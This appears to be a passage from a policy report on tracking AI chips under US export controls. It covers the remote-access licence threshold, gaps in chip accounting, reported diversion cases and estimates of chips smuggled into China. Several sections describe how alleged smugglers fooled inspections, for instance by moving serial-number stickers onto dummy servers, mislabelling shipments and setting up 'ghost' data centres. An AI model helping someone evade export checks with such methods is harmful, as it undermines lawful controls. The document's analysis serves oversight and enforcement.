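| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
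| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is small by industry standards. The 95 servers needed to hold that many chips draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, whereas in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

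TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer rents. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for three years and stay below the threshold, but it would exceed it by renting 800 for one day, which provides about a thousandth as much computing. A limit in chip-days or total operations would be a closer measure of what it takes to train a model, but operators would have to meter and report their customers' use.

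It is also unclear how to count access when a data centre has several customers. WilmerHale describ, BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests adding their access together. Katten advise operators to track the total for each customer group. A data centre renting 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers would need a licence if their access is added together, but not if each customer is counted separately.

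### Linked sites

BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are far apart. Suppose a cloud company gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the two work as one system, the customer has access to 12.7 million TPP and the control applies.

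A customer could also split its business among unrelated providers. Ten operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, for a total of 7,000. Unless the customer joined the chips into one system, each operator's count would be below the threshold. Each operator would be truthful about its own customers, but BIS has no register in which to add up the ten contracts.

### Customer checks and presumed knowledge

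Exporters break the rule only if they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in US export law includes being aware of a high probability of it. This used to favour exporters who heard nothing suspicious. Now BIS expects an exporter to obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks and to be able to hand it over. The checks have to establish whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use until the exporter resolves the doubt.

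A distributor might, for example, want to sell servers to a data centre in Thailand that says its contracts forbid it to identify its tenants. The distributor might have accepted a written assurance under the old guidance, but the new rule requires it to get better information, apply for a licence or give up the sale. This gives the data centre a strong reason to ask its tenants who owns them, without BIS having to visit Thailand.

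The checks must also cover the tenant's customers. A company in Singapore with no Chinese owners is still covered if it uses the computing to train a model for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An exporter or operator can, at least in principle, find out who owns a tenant from corporate records. It is much harder to find out what the tenant does with a finished model, and the evidence will often be the tenant's own promise.

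The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that were already doing so on a "significant" scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the word to mean more than 12 million TPP.

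The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media. The exemption requires a report to BIS, which Katten say must include the customer, the TPP supplied and the checks carried out. According to the rule's introduction, however, operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, so Katten recommend confirming the exemption before relying on it.

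The new control does not cover computing inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Johor might still rent them in Virginia, unless another rule prevents it. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report on the training of large models, but it was still a proposal in March 2025.

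The control on foreign data centres may be open to legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. If a court struck down the control on rented computing, the licences and monthly reports for shipped chips could survive, but they would not show who was using the chips.

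### The gaps in the balance

Setting these duties against the terms of the material balance shows how far they are from a full account:

| Term | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | Nothing general. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have to seek a licence, but other holders do not declare the chips they have. |
| Receipts | Licence applications for some countries and monthly reports for US-owned recipients in five of them. |
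| Shipments | Licences for some re-exports, and Malaysian notices when the exporter suspects misuse. |
| Write-offs | No reports of failed or scrapped chips. |
| Closing stock | No routine count. US officials visit selected buyers. |

BIS has no figure for a company's opening stock, so it cannot tell from its own records whether all the company's chips are still there. Suppose exporters' monthly reports show that an American cloud company received 12,000 chips in Malaysia during 2027, and an inspector finds 15,000 there at the end of the year. If the company started with 3,000, all its chips are present. If it started with 5,000, then 2,000 are gone, and the company may have scrapped them, moved them abroad or lost them to thieves.

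No one keeps a running register of chips. BIS could look up the licence for a server, but it has no central record that the holder must update when the server changes hands. Exporters and data centres mostly keep customer checks in their own files until BIS asks for them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add checks on the location of chips. For now, the rules are much better at creating evidence about a particular sale, which investigators can use once they suspect something, than at revealing that a chip has disappeared.

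### Cost and lost sales

Chip makers have objected to US controls since well before the November rule. In its comments on the foundry rule (SIA 2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that other governments were negotiating trade deals that favoured their own companies while the United States had negotiated none. In later comments on a rule about subsidiaries (SIA 2025), it argued that broad controls by one country alone risk curtailing legitimate trade and weakening American companies against foreign competitors. Lost sales also affect accounting, because if a data centre in Thailand gives up waiting for a licence and buys Chinese chips, BIS loses its means of finding out who uses the computing.

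Compliance also costs money. The law firm Holland & Knight expects it to be a significant new burden for chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud providers. Another law firm, Katten, advises banks that lend to data centres to add export checks to their own procedures.

The available figures on wider losses are mostly from Malaysia. Shares in MN Holdings, one of the companies exposed to the country's data-centre boom, fell by as much as 19% the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The bank CIMB estimated that Malaysia's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction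 is postponed. The loss would be small for an economy that had just grown 5.5% in a year, although a few companies would bear most of it. Neither figure measures the sales American chip makers will lose.

Supporters of the rule answer that some of those sales should never have happened. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting the gaps for years and that the most advanced chips were not for sale to it. BIS's press release (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. This reply is strong where the customer is a Chinese company that could not lawfully have bought the chips, because refusing such a company 2,000 chips makes little sense if it can then rent them across the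 border.

This answer is weaker for a Brazilian university or a Thai bank that has to wait for a licence because of what other buyers in its country might do. BIS can reduce that burden by deciding quickly, but the rule is too new to show whether it will. Record-keeping need not be expensive, since an exporter can take most of a monthly report from its invoices. Finding out who owns a customer's customer, and for whom that company is training a model, will take much more work.

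## How chips have gone missing: the evidence of diversion cases

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he and the company had long denied this. Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and said the chips leaked "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

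Courts have tested little of the evidence. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. A charge is still only an allegation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists many of the known cases with an estimate of the chips involved. The cases below differ a good deal in size and in how far they have got:

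| Case | Quantity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and TSMC | More than 2 million chips | Allegation |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers, or some 80,000 chips | US prosecutors have charged employees |
| Megaspeed | A gap of about 50,000 chips | US, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are investigating |
| Aperia | 917 servers | Singapore prosecutors have charged five people and six companies |
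| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. A shell company owned by Megaspeed's current chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, bought it in November 2023, and Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times the $5.7 million in cash it held at the end of 2023.

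Bloomberg took the import total from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. It also reported how much Megaspeed hardware Nvidia had catalogued at the data centres. Together the two figures make a rough material balance:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Receipts to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Published shipments out | 0 |
| Stock the books predict | at least 136,000 |
| Stock Nvidia catalogued | about 86,000 |
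| Difference | about 50,000 |

The difference is 37% of receipts, and weighing error can't explain it because chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, assuming that most of them were Blackwells. That is more than three times the 32,500 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Some of the gap could be due to timing, since a chip that cleared customs after Nvidia's staff visited would count as received but not found. But more than half the imports were Blackwells, which only began shipping in quantity around the start of 2025, so at least 68,000 chips arrived in roughly eleven months. At that pace, 50,000 chips would take about eight months to deliver, so a lag of a few weeks could explain the gap only if several very large consignments came late.

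The chips could also have been in storage. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times report. Servers often have to wait for a building or a power connection, so this did not prove diversion. But boxed servers are as easy to move as they are to count, and US officials worried that somebody would ship these elsewhere after the inspection.

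Some of the missing chips may also be at other sites. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Thailand, the United States and Australia. A count in Malaysia and Indonesia would not include chips that Megaspeed moved to those countries. Part of the gap might also come from how importers counted chips. If they counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, as Jensen Huang has done in public, the true number of chips received would be at least 34,000 lower.

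Finally, someone may have sent the chips to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went there. The true loss could also be larger than the gap, since the import figure is a minimum and chips that Nvidia catalogued may have left later. Customs totals cannot identify a missing chip, but Nvidia and the server makers could narrow the possibilities by comparing the serial numbers of the chips they shipped with those on the racks.

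### Nvidia's assurance and Megaspeed's own count

In December 2025, Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and had accounted for all the chips on site. Megaspeed denied any illegal transfers and said US and Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of them.

A year later Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia had put the company on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, six months before it gave its public assurance. Unless Megaspeed opened the remaining sites in between, the assurance can have covered only the chips that Nvidia saw, so Nvidia's list could be correct without being complete. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang could have counted every chip only "with his eyes closed" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate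 Banking Committee*). Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector because it had sold billions of dollars of hardware to Megaspeed, the company it was checking.

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The company did not disclose how many chips it owns, which models they are or what BIS had examined on its visits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A law firm working from its client's list of sites could miss an undeclared building unless it also checked the suppliers' shipping records.

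Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. That is almost three times the value of the known imports, but the papers also cover deposits, loans and amendments to older deals, so the total does not show how much hardware Megaspeed received. One entry is an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.45 million each. That is the price of a 72-chip rack, so the order would be for 31,680 chips. An auditor could look for a matching customs entry and then for the racks. The papers do not show any hardware reaching China.

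Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that the chips left the country. Malaysia began requiring export permits only in July 2025, so officials may have no permit records for earlier shipments.

BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof. One of the other companies belongs to Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it omitted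 a designation covering goods made abroad, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

The listing came late. Commerce's monitoring systems had detected suspicious activity in 2024, before any of the at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived. A 90-day training run could have finished several times during the investigation.

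### Super Micro and the dummy servers

US prosecutors allege that employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, used a pass-through buyer to get about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The accused include Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the buyer's orders went there.

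The paperwork for such a sale can be in order. If the seller records 100 servers sent to Thailand and the buyer confirms receiving 100, there is no shipper-receiver difference. Only a physical check at the buyer's premises could reveal the diversion, and the accused had allegedly prepared for one by using a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on genuine servers and moving them to dummies. The genuine servers could then be sent to China while the dummies were kept for inspection.

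An inspector with a list of 100 serial numbers would have found all 100, even though the labels were on the wrong servers. Checking a larger sample would not have helped. Switching the machines on might have revealed the problem, but not if the inspector relied on the serial number shown on the screen. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, which recounts a 2024 report by The Information, describes smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other machines and sometimes changed the number in a server's operating system. Super Micro responded at the time that it complied with US export rules and would act against unauthorised exports. The weakness of label checks was therefore publicly known before the shipments of April 2025.

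Some smugglers have apparently shown inspectors real chips and then moved them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. It also reports an accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in South-East Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. A better test on the first visit would not catch this, so inspectors need to make a second visit at short notice.

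The reliability of checks also depends on who does them. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use them and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to their local salespeople, who, unlike nuclear inspectors, have an incentive to sell what they inspect. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

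### Could the buyer have plugged them in?

US officials argue that Nvidia should have caught the scheme without inspecting any servers. OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity for its purchases, which it did not have. All the AI data centres running in Thailand totalled only a few hundred megawatts, so a new site of that size would have attracted attention.

The officials' figure is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. If all the servers held H100s, they would draw about 105 megawatts before cooling, at 95 servers per megawatt. About half probably held B200s, which need more power. A building's electricity use is a poor guide to how many chips it contains, but its power supply limits how many can run there.

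Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country an opportunity for America, "not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company added that start-ups can borrow against its servers, which helps them secure data-centre space.

Ordering servers without a data centre to put them in is a red flag that calls for questions, but not an automatic refusal. Many honest companies buy hardware early, and a supplier that turned them all away would lose good business. If OBON had simply bought early, thousands of expensive servers should have been sitting in warehouses, losing value every month. Nvidia or Super Micro could have asked for the warehouse addresses and for the contract that would eventually supply the data centre's power. The innocent explanation became weaker as the orders continued without a data centre.

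According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public. In another case, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui in 2026 for allegedly smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips.

### Resellers and small consignments

Much smaller sales can also break the chain of custody. Singapore prosecutors say that Aperia International sold 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware to two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, between May 2024 and February 2025, in 41 transactions averaging about 22 servers each. They have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. They allege that the two companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal conduct by Aperia. In July, prosecutors had charged Aperia and three other firms with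 making false claims when buying servers. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027.

If Aperia misled its supplier about who would use the servers, the supplier's records were wrong from the start. Aperia's later sales did not change those records, because nobody had to report them to the supplier. A registry updated at each transfer might have shown that the servers had changed hands, but only if the parties had recorded the sale. At eight chips each, the 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips, while Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 to Aperia. The Singapore investigation has not found that any of the chips reached China.

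The evidence in the Hao Global case is stronger because it includes a plea deal. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal supports the conclusion that the company's 1,776 H100s reached China.

Federal investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring in 2025 that had allegedly removed Nvidia labels from $160 million of shipments bound for Hong Kong and China. Unlike moving a label to a dummy, removing it is meant to make customs officers less likely to doubt a false description of the goods, so that the shipment can be recorded as an export that needs no licence.

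Other shipments are small enough to escape attention even with a label. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

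Size does not rule out smuggling either. Huang once claimed Nvidia's biggest systems were too large to smuggle. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with sending 74 servers to China, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers.

### A serial number in a loan filing

In November 2026 Bloomberg found a record of one of those large systems in the paperwork for a bank loan. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security. The bank's filing gave the rack's serial number and listed its location as a Shanghai data centre. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* has the full account.

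Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a product of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. The model name matched a rack of the type in the filing. Gigabyte declined to tell the reporters who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy, and said that it complied with the law.

Lenders keep such records to identify collateral they may have to seize, and manufacturers keep them to know which repairs they have to pay for. Although these records weren't designed to track chips, together they contained most of what a registry entry would: the item, its maker, its holder and its location. They didn't identify the first buyer, whom Gigabyte could presumably name from its sales records, or anyone who handled the rack between that buyer and Shanghai.

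The match confirms that Gigabyte made a rack with that number, but not that this rack is the one in Shanghai, since a borrower could have copied the number from a photograph. However, giving a bank a false number would have been risky, and other documents also suggest that such hardware is at the site. A second company there, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200s but gave no serial numbers for them, so nobody could look them up.

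Shanghai Kezhan also appears in customs data, which list an $11 million air shipment to it from Malaysia in May 2025. The shipment was labelled "storage chassis", the housing for a storage server, but its product code was for computing servers. The price was $264,108 per unit, which is far too much for a housing but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. A customs officer could have noticed that the description didn't match the code or the price without opening a box.

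Megaspeed has connections to the site. In 2024 it showed investors a picture of the same project, describing it as its largest data centre without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack there. Even with the other servers in the filings, one rack of 72 chips would account for very little of the 50,000.

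### The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC

Diversion can also happen before there is a finished chip to count. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions.

A foundry makes whatever design a customer sends it. If a front company submits Huawei's design as its own, TSMC can fabricate the wafers, scrap the faulty dies, deliver the good ones and get paid, and its books will be correct except for who is behind the customer. An accountant would find no dies missing. Nvidia would have no record of them either, because they were never its dies. A registry that began with finished, packaged chips would miss the transfer, because the dies leave the foundry before they are packaged.

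In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Some of Huawei's newer processors contain two such dies, so 2 million dies would make at most a million of those processors. That would still be far more hardware than in any of the Nvidia cases. BIS's January 2025 foundry rule addresses this kind of deception.

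### How investigators found out

These cases came to light through evidence other than the holder's own count, as one would expect when the holder is a suspect. Commerce's monitoring systems flagged Megaspeed, and journalists then compared customs data with the capacity of its data centres. Loan documents led to the Shanghai rack, and a laboratory found the TSMC die by opening a finished product. C4ADS works from trade and procurement records. Chinese law does not forbid buying smuggled chips, so universities have little reason to hide their purchases.

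According to Huang, Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. A refusal is a useful signal because it is harder to fake than a label, but it does not prove that chips are missing, since a data centre may have confidential customers to protect.

Another advantage of records from outside the control system is that smugglers often need them to be accurate. A smuggler can gain time by showing an inspector a false serial number, but risks losing a loan by giving one to a lender. Smugglers who pay in cash and buy no warranty leave fewer of these records, so the known cases probably overrepresent large companies that borrow money and publish their contracts.

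Many schemes also need helpers, such as the drivers, warehouse staff and freight agents who move a 1.5-tonne rack. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay such people to come forward. Someone whose original information leads to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

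A chip smuggling bill passed by the US Senate would require BIS to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law, begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and update the informant every 30 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports. Known terrorists and criminals could not collect rewards, nor could federal employees for information they came across in their duties.

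Rewards suit this kind of crime because a warehouse worker can know that a server is a dummy even when its label, invoice and delivery note look genuine. They would work less well against a shell company abroad, because an informant who is owed 30% of the fine gets nothing if the fine can't be collected. The informant would be more likely to be paid if the evidence also implicated an American supplier that could afford the fine. The bill provides no new funds beyond the fines, so BIS would have to investigate more tips with roughly its present staff. CSIS already considers the agency too small to follow chips through complex supply chains.

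The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. The House of Representatives had not passed it by early December, and the bill will lapse if the House does not vote on it before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

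## Estimating the missing chips from sales and trade figures

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling the known cases represent. There is no registry of AI chips, so researchers have used company accounts, customs statistics and press reports to estimate how many exist, who owns them and how many have reached China illegally.

### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but it seldom discloses how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits the revenue between chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's managers say about each quarter's results. It then divides each part by an estimated price per chip.

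The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia earned between $33,000 and $42,000 for each B200 in its large systems, so sales of $10 billion could represent 238,000 to 303,000 chips. That 65,000-chip difference is larger than the gap in Megaspeed's accounts.

Jensen Huang's sales figures from late 2025 were 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell packages, while Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total number of chips was almost right, but its Blackwell figure was about 15% too low. Since a B200 has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the model's total in H100e was about 7% too low. Epoch AI suggests that the model may have credited too much revenue to the older chips or assumed too high a price for the new ones. The evidence is thinner for some other makers, such as Huawei, for which Epoch AI combines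 the estimates of outside analysts.

The supply of parts limits sales, because every leading AI chip needs fast memory and time on a packaging line. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an estimate of how much of this supply the main chip designers consume. The estimate counts parts in the quarter when factories used them, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, so that consumption and supply are comparable. A sales estimate that required more packaging than factories could provide would have to be wrong. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and memory limited it through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala*, an index of that researcher's work, so output in those periods was probably close to the most that the parts supply allowed. But the consumption figures are based on the sales estimates, so this check can show that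 a sales estimate is too high but can't confirm that a plausible one is correct.

Cumulative sales also overstate the number of working chips, because some have already failed. Epoch AI thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years, but outsiders don't know how many have failed so far.

### The remainder

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the estimated total between holders, using company disclosures and analysts' reports. The named holders are the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers as a group, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest of the total goes into a category called "Other". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

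This remainder resembles MUF, but it is the difference between two estimates, with no physical count behind it. Most of it should be chips held lawfully by smaller companies, universities and governments. It also doesn't change when chips are stolen. If a smuggler moves 10,000 chips from a small Malaysian cloud company to Shanghai, Nvidia's revenue stays the same and the chips stay in "Other" until a researcher reassigns them to China.

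Calculation errors also end up in the remainder. Epoch AI launched the ownership data on 6 April 2026 and corrected it nine days later. The original calculation had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so the total counted many of them twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the excess at around 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total. The corrected total agrees with the separate sales data.

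An error of 5% is respectable for an estimate made entirely from outside, but it was more than 1,300 times the 758 H100s at which the US licence requirement for remote access begins. By the 3.3σ rule, detecting the loss of 758 H100s from a stock of 20 million would require a standard deviation of 230, or about 0.001% of the stock. The IAEA expects 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant.

### Chips leaving and chips on sale

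A smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels outside China and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the smuggled total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, and combined the results.

Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. A computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The interval can be no more reliable than the ranges the researchers chose.

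The diversion estimate starts with a list of 2024 and 2025 cases totaling about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that, and neither case is proven. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, went to China. It also subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reports.

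Epoch AI then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light. Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. The report's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but one note gives 10% to 60%.

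A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed, and then the 20% discount, leaves about 150,000 H100e:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e diverted, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is close to the range in the table, so the guess about detection could account for nearly all the spread.

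Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, reporters from two American newspapers found more than 70 distributors, of which they spoke to 25, and nearly 100 shops, of which they spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave numbers. It generally assumes that a dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit is higher for April to July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in those months.

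The simulation also requires an assumption about how closely dealers' sales rise and fall together. If each dealer's sales varied independently, the differences would largely cancel out, as random measurement errors do, and the range would be too narrow. One wrong average would distort the whole total, as a systematic error does, if every dealer were assumed to sell the same average quantity. Epoch AI uses an assumption between these two, in which dealers' sales partly follow the market and partly vary individually. It also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

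Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled to the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is proportionally narrower than that of either simulation. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 may include some from the Super Micro case.

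The median estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, but less than the 1 million H100e that Epoch AI had just removed from its ownership data. That many chips could support about 20 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. Smuggling enough chips for one more such run would add 32,500 H100s to the true total, far too few to notice in an estimate this wide.

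On 30 April 2026 Epoch AI added the smuggling estimates to its ownership data, so China's share in those data can't be used to check how much smuggling there has been.

### Three estimates with shared evidence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report's simulation covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that act as fronts, buying large quantities and sending some of the chips on. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips in three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. For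 example, two dealers with the same supplier could both advertise the same servers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about China and technology, arrives at a cumulative 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, in H100e with 90% intervals, is:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
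| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The two earlier medians add up to 415,000, not 452,000, because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in 2024 as one H100. The CNAS model assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, which have roughly a third of an H100's computing power.

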